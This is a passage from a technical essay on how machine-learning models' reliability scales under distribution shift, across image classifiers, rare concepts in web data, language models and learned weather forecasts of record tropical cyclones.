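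*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar relations for satellite images and wildlife photographs. The relations held across model designs, training settings, training set sizes and lengths of training.

### The line and effective robustness

A straight line in percentage points can't describe very accurate models. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet is

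new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so a model with a perfect score on the old images would still get 9% of the new ones wrong. Later studies stretch both axes near 0% and 100%. A common choice is the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 99.9% into about 3.1. The relation on these axes is

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = m·Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + c

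where ordinary accuracy is accuracy on in-distribution images and shifted accuracy is accuracy on out-of-distribution ones.

Taori and colleagues used the line to separate robustness from accuracy. They imagined one model that goes from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The model that starts at 80% loses less, but it's still worse on the shifted images. A fair comparison asks how each does against other models with the same ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is therefore

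ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

where β is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. On probit axes, β(x) = Φ(m·Φ⁻¹(x) + c).

When Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet models, the accuracy of AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% on the old images to 44.0% on the new ones. PNASNet, the most accurate model on the old images, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The probit transform turns AlexNet's two accuracies into the point (0.164, −0.151) and PNASNet's into (0.950, 0.589). The line through these two points has slope m = 0.94 and intercept c = −0.305.

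ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old images, which is 0.782 on the probit scale. The line predicts 0.94 × 0.782 − 0.305, or 0.431, which converts back to 66.7%. It scored 67.0% on the new images, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points, well within the measurement error. A model that scored 78.3% on the old images and 72% on the new ones would have an effective robustness of 5.3 points.

A model can have high effective robustness (ρ) without being useful. Taori and colleagues found that networks trained to resist deliberate tampering averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames. But for one common design, this training lowered accuracy on the same frames by an average of 8.5 points.

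### Smaller gaps and larger ratios

Recht and colleagues describe robustness as improving with accuracy, since the accuracy gap between old and new images shrinks from 12.5 points for AlexNet to 10.7 for PNASNet. But failures increase proportionally more for PNASNet, which fails 1.63 times as often on the new images as on the old, compared with 1.29 times for AlexNet. On CIFAR-10, the ratio rises from 1.9 for the weakest listed model to 2.8 for the strongest.

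The better model's error rate therefore grows by a larger factor when the images change, even though its accuracy falls by fewer percentage points. For someone who measures reliability in nines (99%, 99.9% and so on), that factor matters more than the drop in accuracy.

The size of that loss at high reliability depends on which axes make the relation a straight line. The table shows three lines extended well beyond the accuracy of the most accurate ImageNet model. The first is the published line, in percentage points. The other two both pass through AlexNet and PNASNet, but one is straight on probit axes and the other on the logit axes that Taori and colleagues used. A logit is the logarithm of the odds of being right.

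| Failures on old images | On new images, percentage-point line | Probit line | Logit line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 9.3% | 0.46% | 0.30% |

All three lines predict ResNet-152's accuracy on the new images to within one percentage point. But when the failure rate on old images is 0.1%, their predicted failure rates on new images differ by a factor of 30.

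### How the exponent changes

A power law between the two kinds of error makes the effect on compute easy to calculate. Excess error is the part of the error above its floor. Suppose that

shifted excess error = K × (ordinary excess error)^k

where K is a constant. If the ordinary excess error is a·C^(−b), substituting it gives

shifted excess error = K·a^k·C^(−k·b)

On shifted data, the scaling exponent is k·b instead of b, so cutting excess error tenfold takes 10^(1/(k·b)) times the compute. This is a larger increase than the same cut requires on the original data when k is below 1, an equal increase when k is 1, and a smaller one when k is above 1. The constant K determines how far apart the two error rates are, but it doesn't affect how much compute must grow for the next cut.

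At b = 0.5, a nine on ordinary data takes 100 times the compute. If there is no floor, a nine on shifted data takes 10,000 times the compute when k is 0.5, about 320 times when k is 0.8 and 40 times when k is 1.25. In general, a tenfold cut in excess error on shifted data takes as much compute as 1/k tenfold cuts in excess error on ordinary data.

The ImageNet results allow a rough estimate of k. From AlexNet to PNASNet, the error rate fell from 43.5% to 17.1% on the old images, a factor of 2.54, and from 56.0% to 27.8% on the new images, a factor of 2.01. Assuming neither error rate has a floor above zero, k is ln(2.01)/ln(2.54), or 0.75. The same calculation for the weakest and strongest listed CIFAR-10 models gives 0.81.

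Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues' ImageNet slope implies that adding one nine takes about a billion times more compute. With k = 0.75, adding a nine on the new images would take about a trillion times more. This illustrates the effect of k and isn't a forecast of actual compute needs.

The same four error rates also fit a different explanation. If 10% of the new images were impossible for any such model to classify correctly, the error above that 10% floor would have fallen from 46.0% to 17.8%, and k would be 1.02. Improving robustness would then take no more compute than improving accuracy until error on the new images neared the floor. Wrong labels are unlikely to cause such a floor, because people had checked the new images carefully and humans score about the same on both sets. Gaps in the training data could cause one.

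### What moves a model off the line

More compute usually moves a model along the line, with higher accuracy on both kinds of image, but not above it. The only change Taori and colleagues found that raised models above the line on several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied data, and the gains were small. On photographs from new sources, effective robustness rose by 2.1 points for a model trained on 11,000 categories of image instead of the usual 1,000, and by 1.5 points for models trained on a billion Instagram images. A large dataset didn't guarantee a gain. Of two models trained on the same 300 million images, one gained 1.1 points and the other fell 0.2 points below the line.

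CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions, rose much further above the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes this to CLIP's training data. A model trained on a random part of the same dataset has lower accuracy but the same effective robustness. Collecting more images of the same kind therefore moves a model along the line, though adding different kinds can move it off.

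Researchers have since disputed how much of CLIP's robustness comes from similarity between its training and test images. A sketch of a banana is unfamiliar to a model trained only on photographs, but a model trained on a large part of the web has probably seen many sketches, so a test on sketches would hardly be out-of-distribution for it. Varied data might also teach a model what bananas have in common across styles, which would help with styles it has never seen. Retraining the model without images that closely match the test images can help separate these explanations.

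The dispute affects how much data robustness requires. If similarity between training and test data explains most of the robustness, a company has to collect data for every condition it cares about, and conditions nobody thought of remain a problem. If models learn something more general from varied data, then data from some conditions also reduces failures in others.

Some shifts don't produce a straight line. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions and for images of tissue samples. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) also plotted several benchmarks on probit axes and didn't always find a line.

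One cause is spurious correlations, in which a feature, such as the grass in most photographs of cows, accompanies the right answer in the training data but not everywhere. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation was curved, even on probit axes, for datasets with spurious correlations and straight for datasets without them.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can make models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. Using more compute to raise ordinary accuracy would then reduce robustness, and no positive k could describe the result.

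### Language models and their training data

The research on images led to similar work on language models, which measures loss instead of accuracy. *LLMs on the Line* used more than 6,000 saved versions of models to test what changes the relation between loss on general text and loss on test questions. It changed one ingredient at a time, fitted a new curve and measured the area between the new curve and the original. Changing the training data gave an area of 0.22. Changing the architecture, the model size, the training settings or the amount of text a model reads at once gave 0.02 each, and changing how the model splits text into tokens gave 0.01.

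Some of the individual results show how large the difference is. The researchers trained two models of about 420 million parameters on each of three datasets. Llama is a transformer, the usual design for language models, and Mamba belongs to a different family called state-space models. These are their average losses on the test questions after about 8 billion tokens of training:

| Training data | Llama | Mamba |
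|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text (mixed sources) | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 4.78 | 4.75 |

Switching architectures changed the loss by 0.16 at most. Switching from C4 to educational pages lowered it by 0.74 for Llama and 0.87 for Mamba.

Which training data worked better depended on the test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Llama had a loss of 2.24 after training on the educational pages, compared with 5.33 after training on C4. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, C4 gave the lower loss, 3.76 compared with 3.96. This fits the view that similarity between training and test data matters a lot.

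Model size had little effect on the curve relating ordinary loss to performance on unfamiliar questions, but larger models still do better because they get further along it. In this study, extra compute helped by lowering the ordinary loss, and the training data determined how much a given drop in loss improved that performance. The models built to test size had at most 420 million parameters, so the result may not hold for today's far larger systems.

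Nobody has a reliable method for choosing training data. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) tested a measure of how much structure a model can learn from a dataset. The measure is low for repetitive text and for random noise. Across five kinds of text, its correlation with average accuracy on other tasks was 0.88, though five data points are very few. Choosing training data by this measure raised the average accuracy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 42.2% to 43.3%.

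### Measured values of k

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) found in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* that the exponent becomes k·b. They trained 528 language models on six datasets, some entirely code and others mostly English, and compared models of the same size trained on the same amount of data. The values of k ranged from 0.88 to 1.13. At b = 0.5, a tenfold cut in excess loss would therefore take about 60 to 190 times the compute, compared with 100 times on the reference dataset.

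Each model in those pairs was trained on the same kind of data it was tested on. The narrow range of k therefore means that code and English have similar scaling exponents, and it doesn't measure how well a model performs when the data shifts. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the same model on two kinds of data, many curves still had a k close to 1. For multiple-choice tests, k was typically below 1, and for models trained on English and tested on code, it was above 1.

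The English models' loss on code has a high floor. With k above 1, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks quickly, but the models still end up much worse at code than a model trained on it. Cutting excess loss with little compute does little to improve a model if most of its loss lies below the floor.

Researchers also disagree on what to call a k below 1. Suppose k is 0.5 and K is 1. When the ordinary excess loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and then to 0.1, the shifted excess loss falls from 0.63 to 0.45 and then to 0.32. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this increasing returns, because each unit of ordinary improvement brings more shifted improvement than the last. Others call it diminishing returns, because each halving of the ordinary excess loss cuts the shifted one by only 29%. Under a power law, each doubling of compute cuts the excess loss by a fixed percentage, so the second description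 is the relevant one for estimating how much compute is needed.

Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) found much lower values in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* They trained more than 120 models on a collection of 2.3 million electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They then tested the models on eleven tasks from other datasets, including detecting structural heart disease and predicting death. Some models were supervised and learned from recordings labelled with diagnoses. Others were self-supervised and learned from the recordings alone, for example by filling in hidden heartbeats. The researchers also compared transformers with ResNets, an older design that looks for local patterns.

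| Comparison | k | Ordinary tenfold cuts for the price of one shifted cut |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, error rates without a floor | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, error rates without a floor | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Language models, each tested on its own kind of data | 0.88 to 1.13 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| ECG, self-supervised transformer (mean) | 0.466 | 2.1 |
| ECG, self-supervised ResNet (mean) | 0.270 | 3.7 |
| ECG, supervised ResNet (mean) | 0.133 | 7.5 |
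| ECG, supervised transformer (mean) | 0.128 | 7.8 |

The ECG values are less reliable than their three decimal places suggest. Of the 44 individual values behind the means, eight are exactly 0.050, probably because the fitting procedure had a lower limit there. One value of 1.628 raises the mean for self-supervised transformers from 0.35 to 0.466. On familiar data, the supervised models were also close to their estimated loss floors, so a small error in the floor changes the excess loss a lot. This is a concern because fits in Ignatov's simulations produced floors that didn't exist.

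The test datasets weren't entirely new to the models either, because the researchers trained a simple final layer on some recordings from each one before measuring the loss. The ordinary loss measures errors in diagnosis for the supervised models but success at tasks such as filling in heartbeats for the self-supervised ones, so a hospital can't decide which model to buy by comparing their values of k.

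On one dataset of heart rhythms, the supervised ResNet had a k of 0.200 and the self-supervised transformer had 0.433. Yet the shifted excess loss fell with training compute at an exponent of 0.358 for the ResNet and only 0.184 for the transformer. At large amounts of compute, cutting that loss tenfold would take about 600 times as much compute for the ResNet and about 270,000 times as much for the transformer. The compute needed depends on the product k·b, so a model with a low k can still need less compute if its accuracy improves quickly.

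### When model size and data have different effects

A single k can't describe robustness when the effect of lowering the ordinary loss depends on how one lowers it. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025) found this in search systems that convert questions and documents into lists of numbers and match them. The researchers trained models on ordinary web searches and tested the English ones on 18 other datasets. Performance on the other datasets improved more slowly than performance on ordinary searches as the models grew, but faster as the training data grew.

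In such a system, k is effectively below 1 for model size and above 1 for data. Lu's formula for the compute exponent, αβ/(α + β), combines the exponents for model size (α) and data (β). Suppose both are 0.4 on ordinary searches, but α is 0.2 and β is 0.6 on unfamiliar ones. Their average is the same, but the compute exponent drops from 0.2 to 0.15 because it depends more on the smaller of the two. A tenfold cut in excess loss then takes about 5 million times the compute instead of 100,000.

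Liu and colleagues estimate that improving a leading retrieval model by 10% on both measures would take 175 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, along with ten times the data. If compute grows with the product of the two, that would require about 250 times as much compute. The estimate is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 90 million parameters. They also tried a method that keeps adjusting the balance between performance on ordinary and unfamiliar data during training, and report that it improved scaling efficiency by a factor of up to 2.5 within a certain range.

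## Rare concepts in web data: what the long tail costs

The web has far more pictures of dogs than of wormsnakes, so a model trained on those pictures has far fewer examples of wormsnakes to learn from. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this imbalance by counting how often thousands of concepts occur in training data and comparing the counts with how well models perform on those concepts.

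### Counting concepts

"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" took 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests, mostly objects with some scenes and activities, and searched for them in five datasets of captioned web images. The largest, LAION-400M, has about 400 million image-caption pairs. A pair counted only if the caption mentioned the concept and a tagging model also found it in the picture. Both checks matter because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and picture had no concept in common.

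Udandarao and colleagues tested 10 versions of CLIP on naming what a picture showed or matching pictures with captions, and also tested 24 models that generate pictures from text. In every comparison, average performance rose by about the same amount each time the number of training examples of a concept grew tenfold. This is the log-linear relation again, with examples of one concept in place of compute. They conclude that success on "zero-shot" tests, for which a model gets no special training, depends on the training data already containing many examples of the concepts tested.

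Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do well on common concepts only because the training pictures of those concepts happen to resemble the test pictures. They removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the tests from a dataset of 200 million and trained models on the rest. These models were much less accurate, but the trend remained. It also held for models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million computer-generated pairs with a different mix of concepts.

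More than two-thirds of the concepts made up an almost negligible part of the web datasets. Largely the same concepts were rare in each dataset (correlations of 0.63 to 0.97), so downloading more web data mostly adds more of the same mix. Udandarao and colleagues built a test called Let It Wag! with 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points.

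### Limits of the straight line

The relation compares different concepts rather than following one concept as its examples increase, and rare concepts may simply be harder. *LIFT+* (2025) reports that CLIP is good at assigning living things to a kingdom or phylum but poor at telling apart the 8,142 species in a wildlife dataset. Many of those species are rare on the web and also look alike. The synthetic dataset best answers this objection because the concepts common in it are not the ones common on the web.

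The published lines also join averages over groups of concepts, which hides much of the variation between individual concepts. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) looked at individual ImageNet classes and found that CLIP's accuracy depended less on class frequency than an ordinary classifier's did, and less still as datasets grew. This result is compatible with the published lines, because many individual concepts can depart from a clean trend in averages.

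Wen and colleagues traced part of the difference to how the models train. An ordinary ImageNet classifier chooses among all 1,000 classes at every step, so the common ones dominate training. CLIP only has to pick the right caption from the current batch, and in their experiment a batch of 1,024 pictures contained about 600 classes. When they made an ordinary classifier choose from a random subset of classes at each step, its predictions became about as balanced as those of a simple version of CLIP. Some of the penalty for rarity therefore comes from the training procedure and can be removed with little or no extra data.

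*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) later reported the basic pattern, with exceptions, for groups of attributes such as viewpoint and weather. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found it in the language model Pythia-12B, whose accuracy on factual questions rises with the logarithm of how often the training text mentions the person or thing asked about.

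### Rare facts in language models

A log-linear trend in accuracy has to bend before 100%. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted a curve that does. They asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and others with fewer than 50, and checked about 8,900 references against databases. For the 16 models with suitable designs and known sizes, the quality of the references followed

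quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = u·log10(P) + v·log10(S) + w

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and u, v and w are fitted constants. The formula accounted for 60% of the variation.

This is the same S-shaped curve that turns Elo ratings into expected scores. In the middle, it looks like a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of P or S. Near the top, the failure rate follows a power law. Udandarao and colleagues' data come mostly from models of middling accuracy, so the log-linear trend they show is compatible with a power law at high reliability.

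In the Llama family, ten times the parameters added about 0.22 to quality, and across model families ten times the publications added about 0.08. If those are the slopes in the middle of the curve, adding a nine of reliability near the top, which means cutting errors tenfold, takes roughly 370 times the parameters or 16 million times the publications. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that a topic gains very little from being slightly less obscure.

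Better algorithms may not help much here either. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 factual questions of varying obscurity. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.91). Newer models were not measurably more accurate than older ones of the same size, although small new models now match much larger old ones on reasoning tests. Li's explanation is that a model can find a more compact way to reason but has to store arbitrary facts, such as a founding year.

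The result comes from a single author at a company, Li, and his choice of questions favours it. He dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which makes accuracy rise more smoothly with model size. If the finding holds, yearly efficiency gains do little for rare facts, even though they shorten the wait for other improvements. But a model can look such facts up, and Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which retrieval succeeded on obscure subjects where memory failed.

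### From a long tail to a power law

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that a few countries, such as the United States and France, get most of the country mentions in the training text of the language model OLMo-2, while the great majority are rarely mentioned. Counts like these often follow Zipf's law, in which an item's frequency is a power law of its rank. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, showed that such a distribution is enough to make error fall as a power law in the amount of training data.

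Suppose the k-th commonest kind of event has a probability p_k proportional to k^(−(1+α)). The smaller α is, the more of the total probability lies far down the list. (This α has nothing to do with the α in Lu's formula.) The learner is a lookup table that is always right about a kind it has seen before and always wrong about a new one. The chance that kind k is missing from n examples is (1 − p_k)^n, so the expected failure rate on the next event is

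failure = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^n

The factor (1 − p_k)^n is near 0 when p_k is well above 1/n, and near 1 when p_k is well below it. The table therefore contains nearly all kinds down to some rank K and few beyond it. At the boundary, K^(−(1+α)) is about 1/n, so

K ≈ n^(1/(1+α))

The kinds beyond rank K have a total probability proportional to K^(−α). Substituting K gives

failure ≈ c·n^(−α/(1+α))

When α = 1, the exponent is 1/2 and each additional nine takes 100 times the data. With the constant c that Hutter derives, the table fails on 10% of events after about 80 examples, on 1% after 7,900 and on 0.1% after 790,000. When α = 0.1, the exponent is 1/11 and each additional nine takes 10^11 times the data. Even reducing failures to 10% of events then takes about 600 billion examples.

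Smith and colleagues measured the tail for 65,026 scholarly concepts and found that a concept's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power −1.23, so α is 0.23. The exponent varied in size from about 1 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for niche topics.

Hutter's formula accounts for data but not model size. If each kind needs its own share of the parameters, the model has to grow in proportion to K, and the operations per example grow with it. Compute C is then proportional to n·K, and the failure rate falls as C^(−α/(2+α)).

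| α | Data for one nine | Compute for one nine, if the model grows with the kinds it stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.23 (scholarly concepts) | about 220,000 times | about 5 billion times |
| 0.1 | 10^11 times | 10^21 times |

The figures in the table are for a network that needs only one example of each kind. A network that needs 100 would need roughly 100 times the data to reach any given failure rate, but the exponent would stay the same.

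Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) explains why a model should learn from single examples. In a long tail, odd examples that occur only once in the training data together represent a sizeable share of future cases, so a model that ignores them as possible labelling errors can't come close to the lowest possible error. In Hutter's setting with α = 1, a table that discarded every kind it had seen only once would fail 1.5 times as often as one that kept them. Memorising rare examples thus lowers the constant factor in the error but doesn't change the exponent. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) questions how far such theorems apply to typical datasets.

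The power law also depends on the tail never ending. The taxi faces only 10,000 rare kinds of event, each occurring on one trip in 100,000, so its long tail does end. If one recording of each kind were enough, failures from unseen kinds would fall exponentially, dropping tenfold with every additional 230,000 trips. Real lists of rare events end too, but often much too late to help. Hutter ran the calculation on the words of a book, where more than half of the distinct words occurred only once. The error roughly followed a power law for a long stretch and began to fall exponentially only when few new words were left.

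### When learning carries over

The derivation assumes that a model learns like a lookup table, so that storing 500 species of snake doesn't help it identify another. This is the weakest part of the derivation, because neural networks generalise, and Hutter doesn't know whether his exponent holds outside his theoretical model.

Generalisation reduces the data needed for each extra nine only if it improves as the training data grows. If a network always handles half of the kinds it has never seen, failures halve but the exponent doesn't change. If its failure rate on unseen kinds instead falls as n^(−c), because it learns more about snakes in general from more data, the two effects multiply and the exponent becomes α/(1+α) + c. With α = 0.1 and a modest c of 0.2, an extra nine takes about 2,700 times the data instead of 10^11 times. For events wholly absent from training, such as record storms,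 a model can rely only on this kind of generalisation.

One way to generalise is to recombine familiar parts. With 1,000 objects and 1,000 backgrounds, all equally common, there are a million possible pictures. A model that memorises whole pictures needs 2.3 million more examples for each extra nine of reliability, while one that learns objects and backgrounds separately needs 2,300. The saving is far smaller if both lists have the same endless Zipf tail, because the second model still fails whenever either part is new to it. Error then falls as the same power of n, the number of training examples, for both models, and the second model's advantage grows only with the logarithm of n.

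*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on photographs of objects that had each appeared in its training data, but never all together. CLIP found the right picture for a caption almost as well with these new combinations as with ones it had seen. The product of the individual objects' training frequencies predicted its success, so one rare object was enough to lower performance on a picture. Some of the new combinations may have appeared in training, though, because the study counted only objects mentioned in captions, which often leave out background objects.

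*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reached a less favourable result with artificial pictures. CLIP had to name an object shown with other things, and its accuracy varied by 18 points depending on how often such things occur together in training data (r = 0.99). On Wiedemer and colleagues' main measure, a result was correct if the right picture ranked in the top ten, which is easier than naming an object shown beside something it rarely appears with. CLIP does seem to recombine what it knows, but it is less accurate when the combination is unfamiliar.

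### Collecting, rebalancing and generating examples

Targeted collection changes the exponent in Hutter's model. If engineers gather each kind equally often, n examples cover about n kinds instead of n^(1/(1+α)), and the failure rate falls as n^(−α). Each additional nine of reliability then takes 10 times as much data when α = 1, and 10^10 times as much when α = 0.1. Targeting cuts this multiplier by a factor of ten for any α, which helps a great deal when the tail is thin but hardly at all when it is heavy, because a multiplier of 10^10 is still impractical.

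This assumes that someone can find rare examples without searching through all the common ones. That's often possible for things with names. Udandarao and colleagues gathered about 450 web pictures for each of their 290 rare concepts. But a rare traffic situation that nobody has thought of has no name to search for, so the number of recordings to search still grows at the old rate. The measured gains from choosing data for a purpose mostly come from broader choices, such as training on educational web pages. Collecting more labelled data without a target helps less. When *LIFT+* trained an extra classifier on top of CLIP, most of the improvement went to common classes.

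Rebalancing uses data that engineers already have. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted training images into up to 50,000 clusters and drew from each in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.2. A cluster 1,000 times as large as another therefore supplied only about four times as many examples. In smaller trials, this method beat drawing equally from every cluster.

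The table gives accuracy before and after several changes that Liang and colleagues report, including the use of captions rewritten by a language model.

| Change | Let It Wag! | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing, LAION-400M | 31.9% to 42.1% | 59.8% to 65.0% |
| Rebalancing, DataComp-DFN (another web dataset) | 35.5% to 46.5% | 64.5% to 69.2% |
| Rewritten captions, LAION-400M | 39.1% to 48.4% | 67.1% to 69.4% |
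| About twice the training, rebalanced LAION-400M | 42.1% to 45.5% | 65.0% to 67.5% |
| Model 2.9 times as large, rebalanced LAION-400M | 42.1% to 44.5% | 65.0% to 70.3% |

Rebalancing added 10 or 11 points on rare concepts and increased computing time by less than a tenth, while doubling the training added 3.4 points. But the gain from rebalancing came once, and the exponent did not improve. On LAION-400M, the failure rate on rare concepts fell as training increased, with an exponent of about 0.09 whether or not the data was rebalanced. On DataComp-DFN, the exponent was about 0.10 with rebalancing and 0.16 without. Each of these estimates rests on two points, and the smaller unbalanced runs used only half of the pictures, so the estimates can rule out little more than a dramatic improvement in the exponent. At an exponent of 0.09, the one-time gain on LAION-400M matched the gain from roughly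 six times as much training.

This is what we would expect from Hutter's model, because rebalancing repeats the rare examples in a dataset but can't add missing kinds. Rebalancing is still worth doing because it takes little compute. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), an open model that works with images and text, used a similar method to choose 85 million training pictures.

As with the new ImageNet pictures, more training narrows the gap between common and rare concepts in percentage points but widens it as a ratio. When Liang and colleagues quadrupled the training on rebalanced LAION-400M pictures, the gap between the two tests shrank from 24.2 points to 22.0, while the ratio of the rare-concept failure rate to the ImageNet rate rose from 1.63 to 1.68. The value of k, as defined for distribution shift, was about 0.83. It was only about 0.26 for the larger model, but that estimate comes from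 one pair of models whose training also differed slightly.

Synthetic captions have had mixed results. Rewriting the captions added 9.3 points on rare concepts, nearly as much as rebalancing. HQ-CLIP, which also learned from generated captions, scored 38.2% on Let It Wag!, while a model that Liang and colleagues trained on less than half as many examples from the same source of pictures scored 42.4%. HQ-CLIP did better on ImageNet. No one has measured whether rewritten captions change the exponent, but they describe pictures already in the collection, so they probably improve the constant instead.

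Fully generated images could in principle supply every concept equally often, as targeted collection does, but only if the generator can already draw the rare ones. Udandarao and colleagues asked three image generators of the time for Let It Wag! concepts and often got the wrong thing, for instance when they asked for an ocarina, a small wind instrument. Newer generators may well do better. Li had the same problem with text when he asked GPT-5 to write factual questions at set levels of obscurity. About 82% of the questions fell in the two easiest of his seven levels, whatever level he asked for, and he had to take most of the obscure ones from databases.

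## Learned weather models and storms stronger than any in training

Rebalancing helps with rare concepts because the dataset has at least a few pictures of them. It can't help with a storm stronger than any in the training data, because there are no examples to repeat. Weather forecasting shows how learned models handle such cases. Forecasters can also compare them with physics-based models, which image recognition doesn't have.

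### How a learned forecast works and what it costs

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for air, heat and moisture one time step after another. This is why finer forecasts have taken so much compute. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. FourCastNet, one of the first, takes in 20 atmospheric variables across the globe and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast to several days.

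Learned models still depend on physical ones. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), most of them rely on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and on the operational analyses of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which are estimates of the atmosphere's current state. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the centre produces these estimates by combining readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short-range forecast. ECMWF is also testing a model that forecasts directly from observations.

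A trained network needs very little compute to make a forecast. ECMWF reports that its learned ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that show the range of possible weather, runs over 10 times faster than the physical system and uses about 1,000 times less energy. But the learned ensemble has a coarser resolution, 31 km compared with 9 km for the physical one (ECMWF, 2025). If doubling the resolution takes eight times the compute, a physical ensemble at 31 km would need only about a fortieth as much, and the learned ensemble would use about 25 times less energy at equal resolution. Training the network takes additional energy, but it is done only once.

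Learned weather models are now more accurate on average than physical ones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 99.2% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time evaluated. Its three-day forecasts were on average as good as those the physical ensemble made 26 hours later. ECMWF found that its own learned ensemble improved on the physical one by up to 25%, but did worse high in the atmosphere.

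### Training without the strongest storms

A gray swan is a weather event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by removing real storms from FourCastNet's training data.

Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, have lower central pressure the stronger they are. Sun and colleagues took the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the hurricane scale. For a control dataset, they removed the same number of moments at random but kept the strong storms. They made two more datasets by removing strong storms from a single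 region, the western Pacific in one and the North Atlantic in the other. They then trained five networks, from different random starting points, on each of these four datasets and on the full dataset.

The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. For each training set, 5 networks forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 5,100 forecasts for each stage of the storms at which forecasts began.

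Networks trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, with some underestimation. Networks trained without them did well for about a day, until the real storm neared 988 hPa, the limit of their training range. Their predicted storms then strengthened much more slowly and barely got below 980 hPa, about 8 hPa beyond that range, when they needed to go at least 18 hPa beyond it. If a forecast started from a storm already past the limit, these networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they predicted a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

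The usual scores didn't reveal this. The networks trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the Category 5 storms. The control networks also did well, so the smaller dataset didn't cause the problem.

All the networks had trained on examples of low pressure, since winter storms outside the tropics often fall below 988 hPa. But those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones get theirs from rising air and condensing water, and the winds around them differ. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped much more. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms predicted intensification for every storm tested there, often to well below 970 hPa, and matched the fully trained networks on 3 of 13. The networks could apply what they had learned in one basin to the other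 because storms in both work in much the same way.

Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same weakness because they train on the same principle. That's plausible but untested, because the experiment covered only one fairly old model and one kind of storm. All the networks were also the same size, so the experiment can't show whether a larger one would extrapolate further.

### Record heat, cold and wind

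Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested more models and more kinds of weather, without retraining any models, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026; first version released August 2025). They compared the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast.

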